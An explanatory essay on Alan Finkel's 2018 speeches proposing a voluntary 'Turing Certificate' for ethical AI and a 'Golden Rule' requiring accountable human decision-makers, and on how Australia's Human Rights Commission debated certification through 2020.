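# Alan Finkel's July 2018 speech on artificial intelligence and human rights

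## Finkel, the Commission and the certification proposal of May 2018

On 24 July 2018 Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist, opened a Sydney conference on human rights and technology with a speech about artificial intelligence, *What kind of society do we want to be?* (2018). He told the audience not to expect a single AI law, and argued for a mix of laws, industry codes and social norms, with a voluntary ethics certificate for some consumer products. The speech is of interest mainly because it launched a three-year inquiry by Australia's national human rights body, whose staff later presented the certificate to the public as an example of how the AI industry might regulate itself.

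### The Chief Scientist and the Commission

Finkel took a doctorate in electrical engineering at Monash University in Melbourne and did postdoctoral research in neuroscience, according to Monash University's *Dr Alan Finkel AO*. In 1983 he founded Axon Instruments, a California company that made precision instruments for drug discovery. He ran Axon for much of his career, and his case for certifying AI draws heavily on what he learned there. He was later Chancellor of Monash, and he served as Chief Scientist from 25 January 2016 to the end of 2020, according to the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Previous chief scientists*.

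The Prime Minister appoints the Chief Scientist, who gives ministers independent advice on science and technology and explains science to the public. The Australian Government's directory lists the office as a "non-statutory advisory structure", meaning that no Act of Parliament establishes it. A Chief Scientist can lead a review at ministers' request, as Finkel did for the national electricity market in 2017, but cannot make rules or punish companies for breaking them. The certificate was therefore Finkel's own suggestion, and his proposing it did not make it government policy.

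The Australian Human Rights Commission (the Commission) operates under an Act passed in 1986 and is independent of the government. It investigates and conciliates complaints of discrimination, reviews laws, makes submissions to parliamentary inquiries and runs education programs. On subjects like AI, it works mainly through public inquiries, which end in recommendations that the government may accept or ignore.

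Edward Santow, Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021, led the Commission's project on human rights and technology. More than 400 people from industry, government and the community attended the conference that launched it, the Australian Local Government Association reported. On the same day the Commission released its *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018) to consult on how Australia should regulate new technology, how to protect people when AI plays a part in decisions about them, and how to make technology accessible to people with disability. Submissions were due by 2 October 2018, and the Commission planned to publish a discussion paper in early 2019 and a final report by early 2020. The final report did not appear until 2021.

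Finkel, a guest speaker at the launch, also sat on the project's Expert Reference Group, a panel of unpaid advisers that included the judge Margaret Beazley, Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs, an accessibility engineer from Cisco and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. According to *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), the group met quarterly and advised on strategy, consultation and recommendations, but the Commission kept sole responsibility for what it published. Members also reviewed the Issues Paper before its release, so Finkel was among the reviewers of a paper that devotes a separate box to the certificate he had proposed.

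### Legislation, co-regulation and self-regulation

Much of the later argument depends on who writes a rule and who can enforce it. With legislation, Parliament passes an Act, often with more detailed rules made under it, and courts or regulators can penalise anyone who breaks it. Australia classifies films and computer games this way. The Issues Paper calls legislation the most transparent and consultative way to make rules, but adds that it is slow to revise and hard to frame for narrow technical questions.

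Under co-regulation, an industry develops and runs its own arrangements, and a law makes them enforceable. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* gives the example of television and radio. Broadcasters' groups draft codes on program content in consultation with the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which monitors the codes and takes up complaints that broadcasters have failed to settle.

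Under self-regulation, the industry writes the rules and is alone responsible for enforcing them, with no such law in reserve. Farthing and colleagues single out this missing "legal backstop" as its defining feature. Australian advertisers, for example, have a code of ethics and a board that hears complaints. An advertiser who defies the board may damage its reputation or lose business, but the code itself carries no legal penalty.

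Finkel's proposal follows much the same logic as official guidance on choosing among these forms, which existed well before anyone applied it to AI. A federal handbook summarised in the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Factors in determining regulatory form* advised government to consider direct regulation for high-risk or high-impact problems. It allowed self-regulation where the risk was low, no strong public interest was at stake and the market could fix the problem.

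### The speech of 18 May 2018

Finkel had proposed the certificate two months before the Commission's conference. He published a version of the proposal on 12 May in a World Economic Forum article, *What will it take for you to trust artificial intelligence?* (2018). Six days later he gave a fuller argument in a keynote address (2018) in Sydney to the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy think tank.

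Finkel opened the address by describing his morning. He had switched on a lamp without fearing electrocution, eaten a toasted sandwich without fearing salmonella, and crossed Elizabeth Street at peak hour with "a red light and a white line" between him and the traffic. Each time, he had trusted strangers with his life. He said this was reasonable because of experience and, more importantly, because he knew that conventions and rules govern what people do. Drivers stop because the law requires it, because waiting your turn is good manners, and because running a pedestrian down would have far worse consequences for them than a short delay. On this account, strangers can trust each other without believing in human goodness, as long as institutions make good conduct normal and convenient.

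Finkel then asked what it would take to extend the same trust to a machine that chats with your child, drives your taxi, or tracks the keystrokes and eye movements of thousands of employees to decide who keeps a job. He told the audience that all of this was already happening.

Finkel traced the unease about AI to two gaps in what people know, the first of which is a lack of information about the present. He said that an estimated 22,000 people worldwide had PhD-level expertise and that many of them worked under commercial or security restrictions, so outsiders learned what a system could do only when its makers chose to show them. His example was Google Duplex, which Google had demonstrated that month. The software telephones a restaurant or hairdresser and makes a booking in a human voice, with an occasional "mm-hmm". After that, he said, every phone call would carry a niggling doubt about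 who was on the line.

The other gap is that people hand over data without knowing what someone may later be able to do with it. Those who uploaded photographs to Facebook probably did not expect software to name everyone in them, infer their tastes and personality, detect certain genetic disorders and package the results for advertisers. They also cannot take the pictures back in any useful sense. This problem is harder than secrecy because full disclosure at the time of upload would not have solved it.

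Finkel rejected both a ban on AI and a free-for-all. A ban in Australia would not stop China, France, Britain or the United States, and it would discourage research in the places where he wanted it to happen, such as universities and Data61, the national science agency's data laboratory. Australia would also lose benefits such as health care tailored to the individual. A free-for-all would let "unscrupulous and unthinking and just plain incompetent people" do their worst, and Finkel thought it the quickest route to the ban he opposed. In the World Economic Forum article, he drew a comparison with earlier scares, which had made the words "gene" and "chemical" so suspect that some consumers could be persuaded to demand food free of genes and water free of chemicals. He could imagine a similar call for an internet free of AI, so he argued for rules partly to protect the technology from a public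 backlash.

Finkel wanted a spectrum of rules for AI like the one that already governs people. That spectrum runs from manners and customs on the left, through codes of conduct inside organisations, standards for manufactured goods, and regulations for medicine, finance and trade, to criminal law and, at the far right, international prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons. The more harm a behaviour can do, the further right it belongs. For AI, Finkel put consumer expectations of digital assistants at the left end and global governance of autonomous weapons at the right. He left the subject of weapons to Toby Walsh, who had organised a 2015 open letter calling for a ban, with more than a thousand signatories, and had just led a boycott that persuaded a South Korean university to renounce such research.

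An Australian Government (1997) report on business regulation had already described a spectrum from self-regulation, with no government involvement, to explicit government regulation. The report ranked rules by the government's part in them, while Finkel ranked them by the harm at stake and extended the spectrum to include table manners at one end and treaties at the other. This wider view let him identify what he called a "worrying void" at the light end. In the World Economic Forum article, he wrote that nobody had set down what good behaviour meant in a social media company's use of AI. Parents set rules before a child misbehaves, and he thought developers should be treated the same way.

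### How the Turing Certificate would work

Companies had begun to fill the void themselves. Google had an ethics board, Finkel noted in the CEDA address, and Microsoft had published a 150-page book on human-friendly AI. He welcomed both and asked who was defining or auditing the standards. A government department might have the staff to vet a supplier. A shopper who does not read the terms and conditions before clicking "Accept" plainly does not. His answer was a trustmark, a label that tells buyers that a product or company has met a stated standard, and he named it the Turing Certificate after Alan Turing, the British mathematician who in 1950 proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for human in conversation. (The name invites confusion with that test, and Government News' *Government should lead AI certification* duly reported that Finkel wanted to certify companies under "The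 Turing Test".)

The scheme would run as follows:

1. An agreed standard sets out what ethical conduct requires, so that developers know from the outset what buyers expect of them.
2. A company that wants the certificate applies for it. No law obliges it to.
3. Independent auditors examine the company's AI products and also its business processes.
4. If both meet the standard, the company may display a symbol, the Turing Stamp.
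5. The auditors go on checking that the company complies.
6. Buyers look for the stamp and favour the companies that carry it.

Finkel modelled the last step on the Fairtrade logo on coffee. The drinker knows nothing about the farm, but the logo indicates that an independent auditor has verified that the price was fair and that no child or slave labour was used.

The audit covers the company as well as the product because software changes after the sale. Finkel observed that a washing machine will be the same machine in five years' time, whereas an app may be radically different in five weeks. A certificate for one version would soon be out of date. The customer also has a continuing relationship with the firm, which stores the data and writes the upgrades, and Finkel wanted that firm to be "ethical through and through". Auditing the company is the part of the design that best addresses the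 worry about foreknowledge. Although auditors cannot predict every future use of a photograph, they can examine how a company decides on new uses and return later to check what it did.

In the version of the speech recorded in CEDA's *Trustmark needed to ensure ethical application of AI*, Finkel insisted that "voluntary" did "not mean self-certification". Companies could choose whether to join, but outside auditors would assess those that did. The Issues Paper later presented the scheme as an example of self-regulation. That is accurate in that no statute would back it, but the outside auditors would make it much stricter than a code that an industry enforces alone.

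Finkel conceded that manufacturing standards are both mandatory and enforceable. But he argued in the World Economic Forum article that mandatory certification would be "cumbersome" for AI, because AI development is more elusive than a factory, which is visible and has an address. A voluntary scheme would let responsible firms, including start-ups, opt in early: "It's better to grow up with standards than bump into them in your teens." This is the weakest part of his case, because if AI development is hard to inspect, any audit is likely to be difficult, whether voluntary or not. The drivers on Elizabeth Street also stop partly because the law requires it, and a voluntary certificate would not give firms that motive.

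### Who would pay

Finkel said that the usual first response to a certification scheme is that it costs money, and that he had once thought so too. When Axon was developing a device for surgeons to implant in people's brains, he expected a long, tortuous struggle with ISO 9000, a family of international standards for managing quality from design through production to maintenance. Instead, he found that the standards were "the scaffold I needed to build a competitive company". They required Axon to build quality into the design, which is cheaper and more reliable than testing finished goods and throwing out the failures. Axon later applied the same practices to its non-medical products, although no medical regulator required it to, because they gave it a commercial edge. Finkel argued that an AI company could expect something similar, and that customers willing to pay a premium would cover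 the cost of certification.

Finkel's first-hand story shows that a demanding standard can pay for itself. But it is one founder's account of one firm, whose customers were laboratories and device buyers with strong reasons to care about precision. Axon's experience doesn't show whether people choosing a phone app would pay more for ethical conduct. Finkel recognised part of this difficulty in his World Economic Forum article, where he wrote that companies would have a commercial reason to comply only if companies, consumers and governments could all trust the system.

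Finkel applied the same reasoning to Australia as a whole. Its farmers and universities compete on quality, and their reputation earns them a premium abroad, so he thought the country had more to gain than most from a global scheme that rewarded quality in technology. That month's federal budget had set aside about $30 million for AI, including a national ethics framework, which he called a "promising first instalment".

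Finkel mainly had government in mind as the premium customer. Some agencies were already building AI into staff recruitment, and others were exploring it for decision-making and service delivery. Those contracts would be valuable, and he said that demanding a Turing Stamp from every bidder would "send a powerful signal". A buyer this large would get the scheme through its most difficult stage, when few firms hold the stamp and few shoppers recognise it. Government News reported that Richard Kimber, head of the Australian AI start-up Daisee, spoke at the same event and backed the certificate.

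Requiring the certificate for government purchases would also make it effectively compulsory for companies that depend on public contracts. This comes close to what the Australian Law Reform Commission calls quasi-regulation, in which government influences businesses to comply without making formal rules. Software that screens job applicants or helps to decide what a citizen receives can do much more damage than a digital assistant, yet in May Finkel was willing to use the same certificate for both. By July he had limited it to low-risk consumer technologies.

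## What Finkel said on 24 July 2018

Finkel built the speech around a lunch to which he had taken his mother and her best friend a few weeks earlier. Both women were in their nineties, and he tried to entertain them with news of artificial intelligence. He called the friend Aunty Rosa, a pseudonym. He showed them how Siri could place a call on his iPhone, then described Google Duplex and speculated that it might one day speak in its owner's voice. Next he described "Amy Ingram" and her "brother robot" Andrew, software assistants that set up meetings by email and can read their users' diaries and contact lists. He then told himself to slow down, and warned that someone could hack Amy and Andrew for financial secrets, or that a parliament could require them to report anything suspicious about their users.

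Finkel then turned to darker examples. In China, he told the two women, face scanning stops people from going back for more toilet paper and identifies individuals in the street or at concerts. Some Chinese cities give residents a Social Credit Score, which falls when a camera catches them littering or jaywalking, and a low score can lose them a job, a bank loan or permission to leave the country. Police in some countries use AI to choose whom to watch before any crime has happened, and welfare agencies use algorithms to work out which children to take from their parents. The list goes from tools that people choose for convenience to systems that the people subject to them cannot refuse. Finkel's two remedies later divide along much the same line.

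Finkel's description of social credit was partly right. Several cities, including Rongcheng in Shandong province, ran points schemes. But China had no single score for every citizen, and the harshest penalties came mainly from separate blacklists, especially the courts' list of people who defy judgments. A court can stop someone on that list from buying an air ticket without using AI. The example is therefore better evidence of what a state can do with shared records than of what cameras and algorithms add.

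### Punch cards and the "humane society"

Aunty Rosa had tears in her eyes as Finkel talked. She had survived the Holocaust by hiding in Lithuania for four years, in fear of neighbours, shopkeepers and false friends. Finkel told the conference that data had made a crime on that scale possible. The Nazis drew on census and medical records, and even scientific studies. They sorted people with tabulating machines, which read characteristics such as gender, age and religion from holes punched in paper cards. He said they used the same technology to schedule the trains to the death camps.

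IBM's German subsidiary did supply such machines, and officials used them to process the 1939 census, which asked about Jewish grandparents. Historians disagree about how much the cards contributed to the killing, since police also worked from ordinary paper lists. Finkel's account fits Lithuania poorly, because German units and local collaborators shot most of the country's Jews in 1941, close to the victims' homes, without needing trains or tabulators. Aunty Rosa herself feared informers. Her story supports a worry about surveillance more than it supports the claim that data technology made the genocide possible.

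After the war she came to Australia, where, Finkel said, people trusted the government and each other. The same technologies helped to plan cities, run hospitals and enrol every child in school. She could get a driver's licence without fear and feel grateful for her Medicare card, which gave her access to public health insurance. Finkel used this contrast to make the speech's central claim, that a technology does harm or good depending on the society that governs it. In May he had explained trust mainly as the product of rules that make strangers behave well, but in July he also asked whether the government that makes the rules deserves trust.

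He then linked AI's benefits to particular human rights. Self-driving cars could give older people and people with disability the right to ease of travel. For the right to found a family, he cited Sydney researchers who were using AI to choose which embryos to implant in IVF (in vitro fertilisation). He said software could make that choice "far more swiftly and reliably" than doctors, but gave no figures. Another speaker, Emma Bennison of Blind Citizens Australia, gave better first-hand evidence of what technology can do for people with disability. Quoted in CIO's *Human Rights Commission*, she described using an app called Aira to find a café near an unfamiliar building. A remote assistant watched through a camera on her glasses, guided her to a seat and took her through the menu. Bennison said the experience had reduced her to tears.

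To illustrate the right to freedom from slavery, Finkel described how border agencies search for trafficking victims by comparing photographs of missing women with the faces of women crossing borders or appearing in millions of online advertisements. The technique is much the same as the one he had described in China, but few people would oppose this use. It still reduces privacy, because software cannot find one missing woman in a crowd without scanning everyone else, and Finkel did not weigh that loss.

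Australia was also a less convincing example of a humane society than he suggested. Alongside his remarks, CIO described a New South Wales Police program, the Suspect Target Management Program, which used data and algorithms to predict who would offend. It overwhelmingly targeted Aboriginal youths, some as young as ten. An Aboriginal child under 15 was almost 31 times more likely than a white child to be on its list. Finkel had spoken of predictive policing in "some countries", but New South Wales, where the conference was held, practised it too. A defender could reply that the program supports his point, because a society that governs a tool badly gets bad results. That answers the objection, but it also means that being a liberal democracy is not a safeguard in itself.

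Census records also outlast the governments that collect them, and a later government may not share the values of the one people trusted with their answers. Finkel had made nearly the same argument about Facebook photographs in May. He left it out in July, although the Nazis' use of ordinary public records illustrates it far better than the photographs do.

### The lesson from IVF

Finkel cited IVF as evidence that Australia could govern a frightening technology well. Louise Brown, the first baby born through IVF, would turn forty the next day. He recalled that people had expected deformed babies, or humans made in batches in factories. Australia had no existing rules to copy, so it wrote its own. He said it was the first country to collate and report the outcomes of IVF births, and the first to publish national ethical guidelines on the procedure. Medicare helped families with the cost,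 and clinics worked together, which raised success rates across the country.

From this he drew his best-known line, that Australians should not expect a "one-shot, set-and-forget AI law". IVF had become routine through laws and regulations, industry codes and practices, and social norms, all of which changed as the technology improved and the public grew comfortable with it. He wanted a similar spectrum for AI. Finkel was rejecting the idea that Parliament could pass one Act and consider the job done, not legislation itself, which came first in his list of what had worked for IVF.

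The history he left out supports legislation more strongly than the speech did. In 1984, only six years after Louise Brown's birth, the state of Victoria passed the Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act, generally regarded as the world's first statute on IVF. A dedicated law was thus part of the Australian model almost from the start, but it became outdated. Victoria restricted treatment to married women, and later to women with husbands or male partners, until the Federal Court held in 2000, in *McBain v Victoria*, that the restriction conflicted with the federal Sex Discrimination Act. This is good evidence against set-and-forget laws. It is also awkward for Finkel because the rules themselves discriminated, which was surely worth mentioning at a human rights conference.

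IVF was also easier to govern than AI is. It took place in clinics, on patients who had asked for it, and everyone agreed that success meant a healthy baby. An algorithm may affect people who have never heard of it, and they may want something different from it than its owner does.

Finkel acknowledged some of this the same day in an interview on the sidelines of the conference, reported in iTnews' *Australia's chief scientist Dr Alan Finkel has cautioned that companies and corporations* (2018). He said legislating would be very difficult because AI is a "pervasive technology" that "touches all of us and can't be avoided". For the same reason, he said, government would probably have to take the lead faster than it had on IVF. Doctors and patients had begun that work together in clinics, government had followed, and the path from the first human intervention to a national register had taken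 "almost a decade". The article dates the register to 1979, which fits that figure only if the count starts well before Louise Brown was born. Santow agreed but described AI as a step change with few easy comparisons in history, which somewhat weakens the analogy with IVF.

Finkel argued for law much more firmly in his interview with iTnews than in the speech. He praised Google and Salesforce, both of which had sent speakers, for their "enlightened corporate approaches", but warned that companies could not be left to settle the ethics of technology on their own. He said Australians first had to agree on the boundaries that legislation should protect. He worried about a "new parallel society", in which some people create and control the technology and the rest live with the consequences. He admitted that agreements would restrain only those willing to keep them, so governments would also need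 some way to stop bad actors. The interview shows that Finkel did not favour leaving things to the market, although the certificate proposal on its own could easily give that impression.

### A mark for consumer products and a rule for government

Finkel argued for a range of rules and made a proposal for each end of it. For smartphone apps and digital home assistants, he proposed the Turing Certificate. He now specified that a designated expert body would write the standards in close consultation with consumer groups and industry. He also said the voluntary system "would be suitable only for low-risk consumer technologies".

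The low-risk limit makes the proposal easier to defend, since a voluntary label is a poor safeguard against losing a job or a benefit. But it also gives up the government contracts that Finkel had counted on in May to get the scheme started, so the scheme would rely on consumers' purchasing power alone. Information Age reported the Fairtrade comparison, the expert body and the independent audit, but not the low-risk limit or Finkel's proposals for government.

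That proposal was the Golden Rule, which Finkel credited to Michael Pezzullo, secretary of the Department of Home Affairs, the ministry responsible for immigration and domestic security. It forbids any robot or AI system from taking away a person's "right, privilege or entitlement" unless the loss can "ultimately be linked back to an accountable human decision-maker". Finkel said Pezzullo had proposed it the week before, for every government decision that affects a person's fundamental rights. He called it "a partial answer" to his question about what kind of society Australians wanted.

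The occasion was probably Pezzullo's address to the Australian Security Summit in Canberra that month. This is unconfirmed, because *Data, collaboration key to national and border security* (Bushell-Embling, 2018) and *Michael Pezzullo on restoring public trust in governments and getting around encryption* (Easton, 2018), two press reports of the address, do not mention the rule. According to these reports, Pezzullo said his department had granted an extra 1.3 million visas since 2014–15 with 200 fewer staff, partly because of automation, and that its predictive models had produced leads on visa applicants who were not on any watch list. Bushell-Embling reported that he wanted officers to draw on the most sensitive datasets in a way "increasingly reliant on automated analysis and assessment".

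The Golden Rule does little to restrain surveillance, though it is consistent with all of this, since an official can favour both mass data analysis and human responsibility for the result. A government could film every street and score every traveller while keeping a named official answerable for each visa it cancelled. Aunty Rosa had asked how Finkel would protect her daughter and granddaughter from "living in a world in which we are constantly monitored". The certificate would not protect them either, because it covers products that people choose to buy. Protecting them would require some limit on what the state may collect, and Finkel proposed none. Other speakers at the conference were unlikely to press him on this. CIO noted criticism that only one speaker, Brett Solomon of the digital rights group Access Now, came from anything like a civil liberties organisation.

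### A voice assistant and a welfare payment

Two invented cases show how the remedies would work. In the first, a company sells a voice assistant for the home. The expert body's standard might let the device record only after its owner says a set phrase, and require the company to delete recordings within thirty days. An auditor checks the device and how the company handles data, and the company displays the mark. Two years later, a software update starts sending transcripts to an advertiser. If the auditor catches this, the company loses the mark and may lose some sales.

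The family can switch to another brand, but they would need privacy or consumer law, not the certificate, to recover their transcripts or get compensation. It is also doubtful that a microphone in the living room belongs at the low-risk end, given what Aunty Rosa feared. In a later keynote in *AI*, Finkel (2020) complained that legislation, guidelines and appeals to better judgement had done little to change the business models of companies that process people's data on their own servers. He hoped for phones powerful enough to interpret a question on the device and consult the cloud anonymously, which would protect the family whether or not the company behaved well.

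In the second case, a welfare agency's program compares a woman's payments with her tax records, infers that she has under-reported her income and cuts her payment by $150 a fortnight. She cannot take her custom to another welfare agency, so a trustmark gives her no leverage. The Golden Rule gives her something better, because a human being has to answer for the cut. (The Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts by automated calculation, was already running when Finkel spoke.)

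How much this helps depends on what that person does. An officer might read her file before anything happens. Another might approve 200 cuts in a working day, spending a little over two minutes on each and accepting the program's answer every time. Or a senior official might sign off the program once and leave the computer to make every cut unaided. All three arrangements satisfy the wording, since someone can "ultimately" trace the decision to a named official. Under the rule, that official takes the blame afterwards, but nobody has to consider the woman's circumstances before the cut is made.

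The Department of Home Affairs' practice shows a stricter way to apply the principle. In a 2021 answer to a freedom of information request, the department stated that the relevant computer systems "can only issue grant decisions", meaning they could approve an application but not refuse one. This is sensible because a mistaken approval rarely hurts the applicant. *iDecide*, a paper on the Federal Court of Australia's website, also includes automatic visa grants among the established uses of automation in government, which it traces back to the Department of Veterans' Affairs in 1994.

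Software can still shape a refusal that a human makes. Home Affairs had said in January 2018 that AI assessments of visa applicants would not count as decisions and that the department would keep ultimate responsibility, according to iTnews' *Australia's new visa system could use AI to spot dubious applicants*. The assessments would let staff concentrate on "higher risk clients". An officer who opens a file already labelled high-risk starts from the software's assessment and needs a reason to depart from it. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, sensibly defines automated decision-making more broadly, to include systems that only recommend a decision to an official.

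The problem has continued since the speech. In *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the federal complaints investigator, examined the case of "Mr D", who had complained about how Home Affairs handled protection visas for his family and a related bridging visa. The Ombudsman concluded from the case that agencies in general must be willing to check automated decisions. Home Affairs' *AI Transparency Statement* promises "ongoing human monitoring and decision making", but human involvement protects people only if officials have the time, evidence and authority to overrule the output.

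### What the speech left out

Neither remedy covers the large area between the voice assistant and the welfare agency. Banks that refuse loans, insurers that raise premiums and employers that sack people on the basis of an algorithm's output are all private, and none of these decisions is low-risk. In May Finkel had raised the case of an employer who tracks keystrokes and eye movements. In his 2020 keynote he noted that existing regulation would cover some AI applications, such as medical devices and cars. But for most private decisions of this kind, he expressed only a general hope in the July speech that the right laws and codes would follow.

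Finkel also said little about bias. He presented predictive policing and child-removal algorithms as forms of intrusion, and did not ask whether they make more mistakes about some groups than others. The Golden Rule is poorly suited to finding such mistakes. Officers in the New South Wales program could have given a plausible reason for listing each child, and the 31-fold disparity would still have appeared only when someone counted the whole list.

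In the speech, Finkel discussed accountability but did not say whether the woman in the welfare example should get her money back, or who would decide. Two years later he drew a further principle from the rule, that people should always have the right to appeal an AI decision to a human adjudicator. That is an improvement, but only for people who know an AI system was involved. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner later examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported.

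Finkel said almost nothing about risks from much more capable AI. He mentioned weapons as a matter for global agreement and otherwise discussed systems that people direct. In an April 2019 keynote published by Australia's Chief Scientist (2019), he retold Isaac Asimov's complaint that stories of a robot apocalypse reveal nothing useful about people's relationship with technology. Asimov thought his fictional laws of robotics merely codified principles that humans already shared. Finkel has since given the subject more attention. According to a summary in AInauten News' *One of science fiction's greatest writers warned us about a AI* (2026), he wrote in the *Guardian* in August 2026 proposing three laws for AI modelled on Asimov's, prompted partly by Elon Musk's prediction that AI-powered robots may eventually stop taking orders from people.

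## How the certificate was debated, 2018 to 2020

The Commission published its Issues Paper on the day Finkel spoke, and the certificate it put out for consultation differed from the one in his speech. The Issues Paper, drafted by Edward Santow and three colleagues, describes the "Turing Stamp" twice, in its own box and in the chapter on AI and decisions.

### From ethical conduct to human rights

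In May Finkel had wanted a way for consumers to "recognise and reward ethical conduct". The drafters quoted the phrase but then said the stamp would reward companies for acting "in accordance with their human rights obligations". In the later chapter they described it as a way to assure people that a product met standards protecting their basic human rights.

One advantage of the change is that human rights law has treaties, statutes and decided cases, so an auditor would have more to work from than a company's own idea of decency. But the change also narrows the scheme. An app that keeps a teenager scrolling until two in the morning may not breach anyone's rights, yet most parents would expect an ethics certificate to address it.

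The word "obligations" is also a problem, because human rights treaties bind the countries that sign them, not companies. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Input Paper* (2018), written that August for a study of AI, acknowledges this and adds only that there is "growing acceptance" of a responsibility on non-government actors. Australian companies do have firm duties under discrimination and privacy law. A shopper would learn very little from a stamp for obeying those laws, and certifying anything beyond them would need a new standard, which Finkel had left to an unnamed expert body.

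The drafters also left out the low-risk limit that Finkel announced that day. They probably worked from his May article, which they quoted and which doesn't mention the limit. The omission matters because the second mention of the stamp comes in a discussion of biased software that denies people home loans or insurance. They argued that bias often shows up only after a system has made many decisions, and that its victims can rarely be put back where they were. They compared the software to a judge who sentences young people too harshly, and argued that the courts should correct each sentence but that it would be better never to appoint the judge.

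That is a good argument for checking systems before anyone uses them, but it gives little support to a voluntary check, since the lender with the most biased software has the least reason to apply for one. The drafters listed other options alongside the stamp, including an "Algorithm Review Board" proposed by News Corp and impact assessments in which public agencies would examine their own systems and outside researchers would review the results. The assessments would suit the lending example better if the law extended them to banks.

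### The first submissions and the white paper

Farthing and colleagues list the University of Melbourne, the Castan Centre for Human Rights Law and Deloitte among the organisations whose 2018 submissions referred to the Turing Stamp, though a submission could discuss the scheme without endorsing it. They also record interest from Deloitte and Google in trustmarks for AI more generally. The University of Melbourne later recalled that it had promoted a general principle of "Human Rights by default", which fits better with duties on every developer than with a voluntary certificate.

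Four weeks after submissions closed, Consultancy.eu's *Deloitte launches certified quality mark for AI and Robotics* (2018) reported that Deloitte was offering its own certification system with a responsible robotics organisation. Deloitte had a commercial interest in the debate, since a firm that sells audits gains when customers demand more of them, but the launch showed that at least one large auditor thought certification was feasible.

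In early 2019 the Commission and the World Economic Forum published a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence: Governance and Leadership*, on whether Australia needed an organisation to lead responsible innovation in AI and how one should operate. The certificate had nobody to write its standard or supervise its auditors, and such an organisation could have done both. But the white paper also moved the discussion from labels to institutions, which increasingly became the Commission's own focus.

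The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2019), a Canadian research group, warned the Commission that a certificate could do more harm than no certificate at all. It gave the example of ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A company can be certified even if the assessment covered only some of its systems. The Statement of Applicability sets out how far the company applied the standard, but outsiders usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see it. Customers who don't know this assume the certificate covers the whole company, which the institute called "a hollow affirmation".

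Finkel's scheme could avoid this problem if the standard fixed the scope of the audit and required companies to publish it. A toy maker could not then certify only its billing system and put the stamp on a talking doll. Few buyers would read the published scope, but journalists and competitors would, and they have reason to expose a misleading claim.

### The Discussion Paper of December 2019

By the end of 2019 the Australian Human Rights Commission was mainly interested in law. Its *Discussion Paper* (2019) proposed that the use of AI should comply with human rights law and minimise harm, and that someone should be accountable for it. In a media release, *Commission calls accountable AI*, the Commission complained about technology being "beta tested" on vulnerable people and about AI in high-stakes decisions.

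Certification got one sentence, inside Proposal 13. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form*, which reproduces every proposal, shows the Commission asking for a government taskforce on "human rights by design" in AI-informed decision making. It added that a "voluntary, or legally enforceable, certification scheme should be considered". The Commission was much more definite elsewhere. It asked the government to:

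- let people sue over serious invasions of privacy (Proposal 4);
- require that people be told when AI plays a material part in a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on them (Proposal 5);
- let anyone who would have been entitled to reasons from a human demand a plain explanation and a technical one (Proposal 7);
- presume that whoever deploys an AI decision system is legally liable for its use, unless they prove otherwise (Proposal 10);
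- suspend the use of facial recognition in significant decisions until a proper legal framework exists (Proposal 11).

These proposals would do more than the Golden Rule for the woman whose welfare payment a computer cuts. She would learn that AI was involved and, if she was entitled to reasons, could have an expert test them. The presumption of liability also covers banks and employers, while Finkel's rule covered only government. Proposal 18 kept a version of his May idea about public purchasing, but made adequate human rights protections, rather than a stamp, a condition of the contract.

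The scheme in Proposal 13 also covered different products from Finkel's, so arguments about one did not necessarily apply to the other. Finkel wanted a mark only for low-risk consumer products. The Commission's taskforce would work on AI-informed decision making, which the Commission defined as decision making with serious consequences. That includes software that ranks job applicants but not a voice assistant that plays music. The Commission's focus on riskier uses is easier to defend because its proposal included the option of legal enforcement.

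The white paper's question had meanwhile become Proposal 19, which was to create an independent AI Safety Commissioner who would monitor the use of AI and build the expertise of existing regulators.

### Expertise, scope and software updates

The most pointed comments on certification came in response to the Discussion Paper. According to Farthing and colleagues, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which regulates privacy, supported a scheme that would tell people about the privacy credentials of the businesses they deal with. Such a scheme is more modest than certifying ethics, and more workable, because the Privacy Act already supplies principles to audit against. The European Union's data protection law similarly encourages voluntary certification. Each certificate lasts at most three years and does not change the company's legal duties.

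The Actuaries Institute opposed a single scheme for all AI and wanted certification to be specific to each sector and proportionate to the risk. This was a reasonable objection, because "low-risk consumer technologies" could include both a chess game and a sleep tracker, and useful audits of the two would have little in common. The best reply is to follow the model of the quality standards that Finkel had used at Axon. ISO 9001, the general standard in the ISO 9000 family, sets requirements for how a company controls its processes, and separate standards add requirements for industries such as medical devices and cars. An AI mark could likewise have a common core on data handling and complaints, with further tests for each type of product. This would cost more to run and be harder to explain on a label.

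The Digital Industry Group, whose members included Google and Facebook, cautioned against any certification scheme and doubted that there was enough expertise to govern one. Finkel's remarks in May about how few people had advanced knowledge of AI support that doubt. But much of an audit doesn't require such knowledge. A competent examiner can check whether a company deletes recordings when it promises to, or whether anybody answers complaints. Auditors now certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI published in 2023, so a shortage of willing auditors has not been the obstacle. The objection still applies to harder checks, such as whether a model treats some customers worse than others.

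More auditors alone would not solve the problem of software updates. An app updated every fortnight goes through about 26 versions between yearly audits, and a model retrained on new data can behave differently even if nothing on the screen has changed. Partly for this reason, Doteveryone, a British think tank that explored its own trustmark around this time, rejected a mark based on a product's features and focused on how companies develop and maintain their technology. Finkel's plan to audit the company as well as the product is a fair answer in principle, but it works only if the audits take place. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe, which sold a well-known privacy seal for websites, with failing in more than 1,000 cases to carry out the annual rechecks it advertised, and TRUSTe settled. A sounder scheme would require companies to report major changes, trigger a new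 check each time, and pay auditors from a common fund so that they had less to fear from failing a client.

### Whether people act on trustmarks

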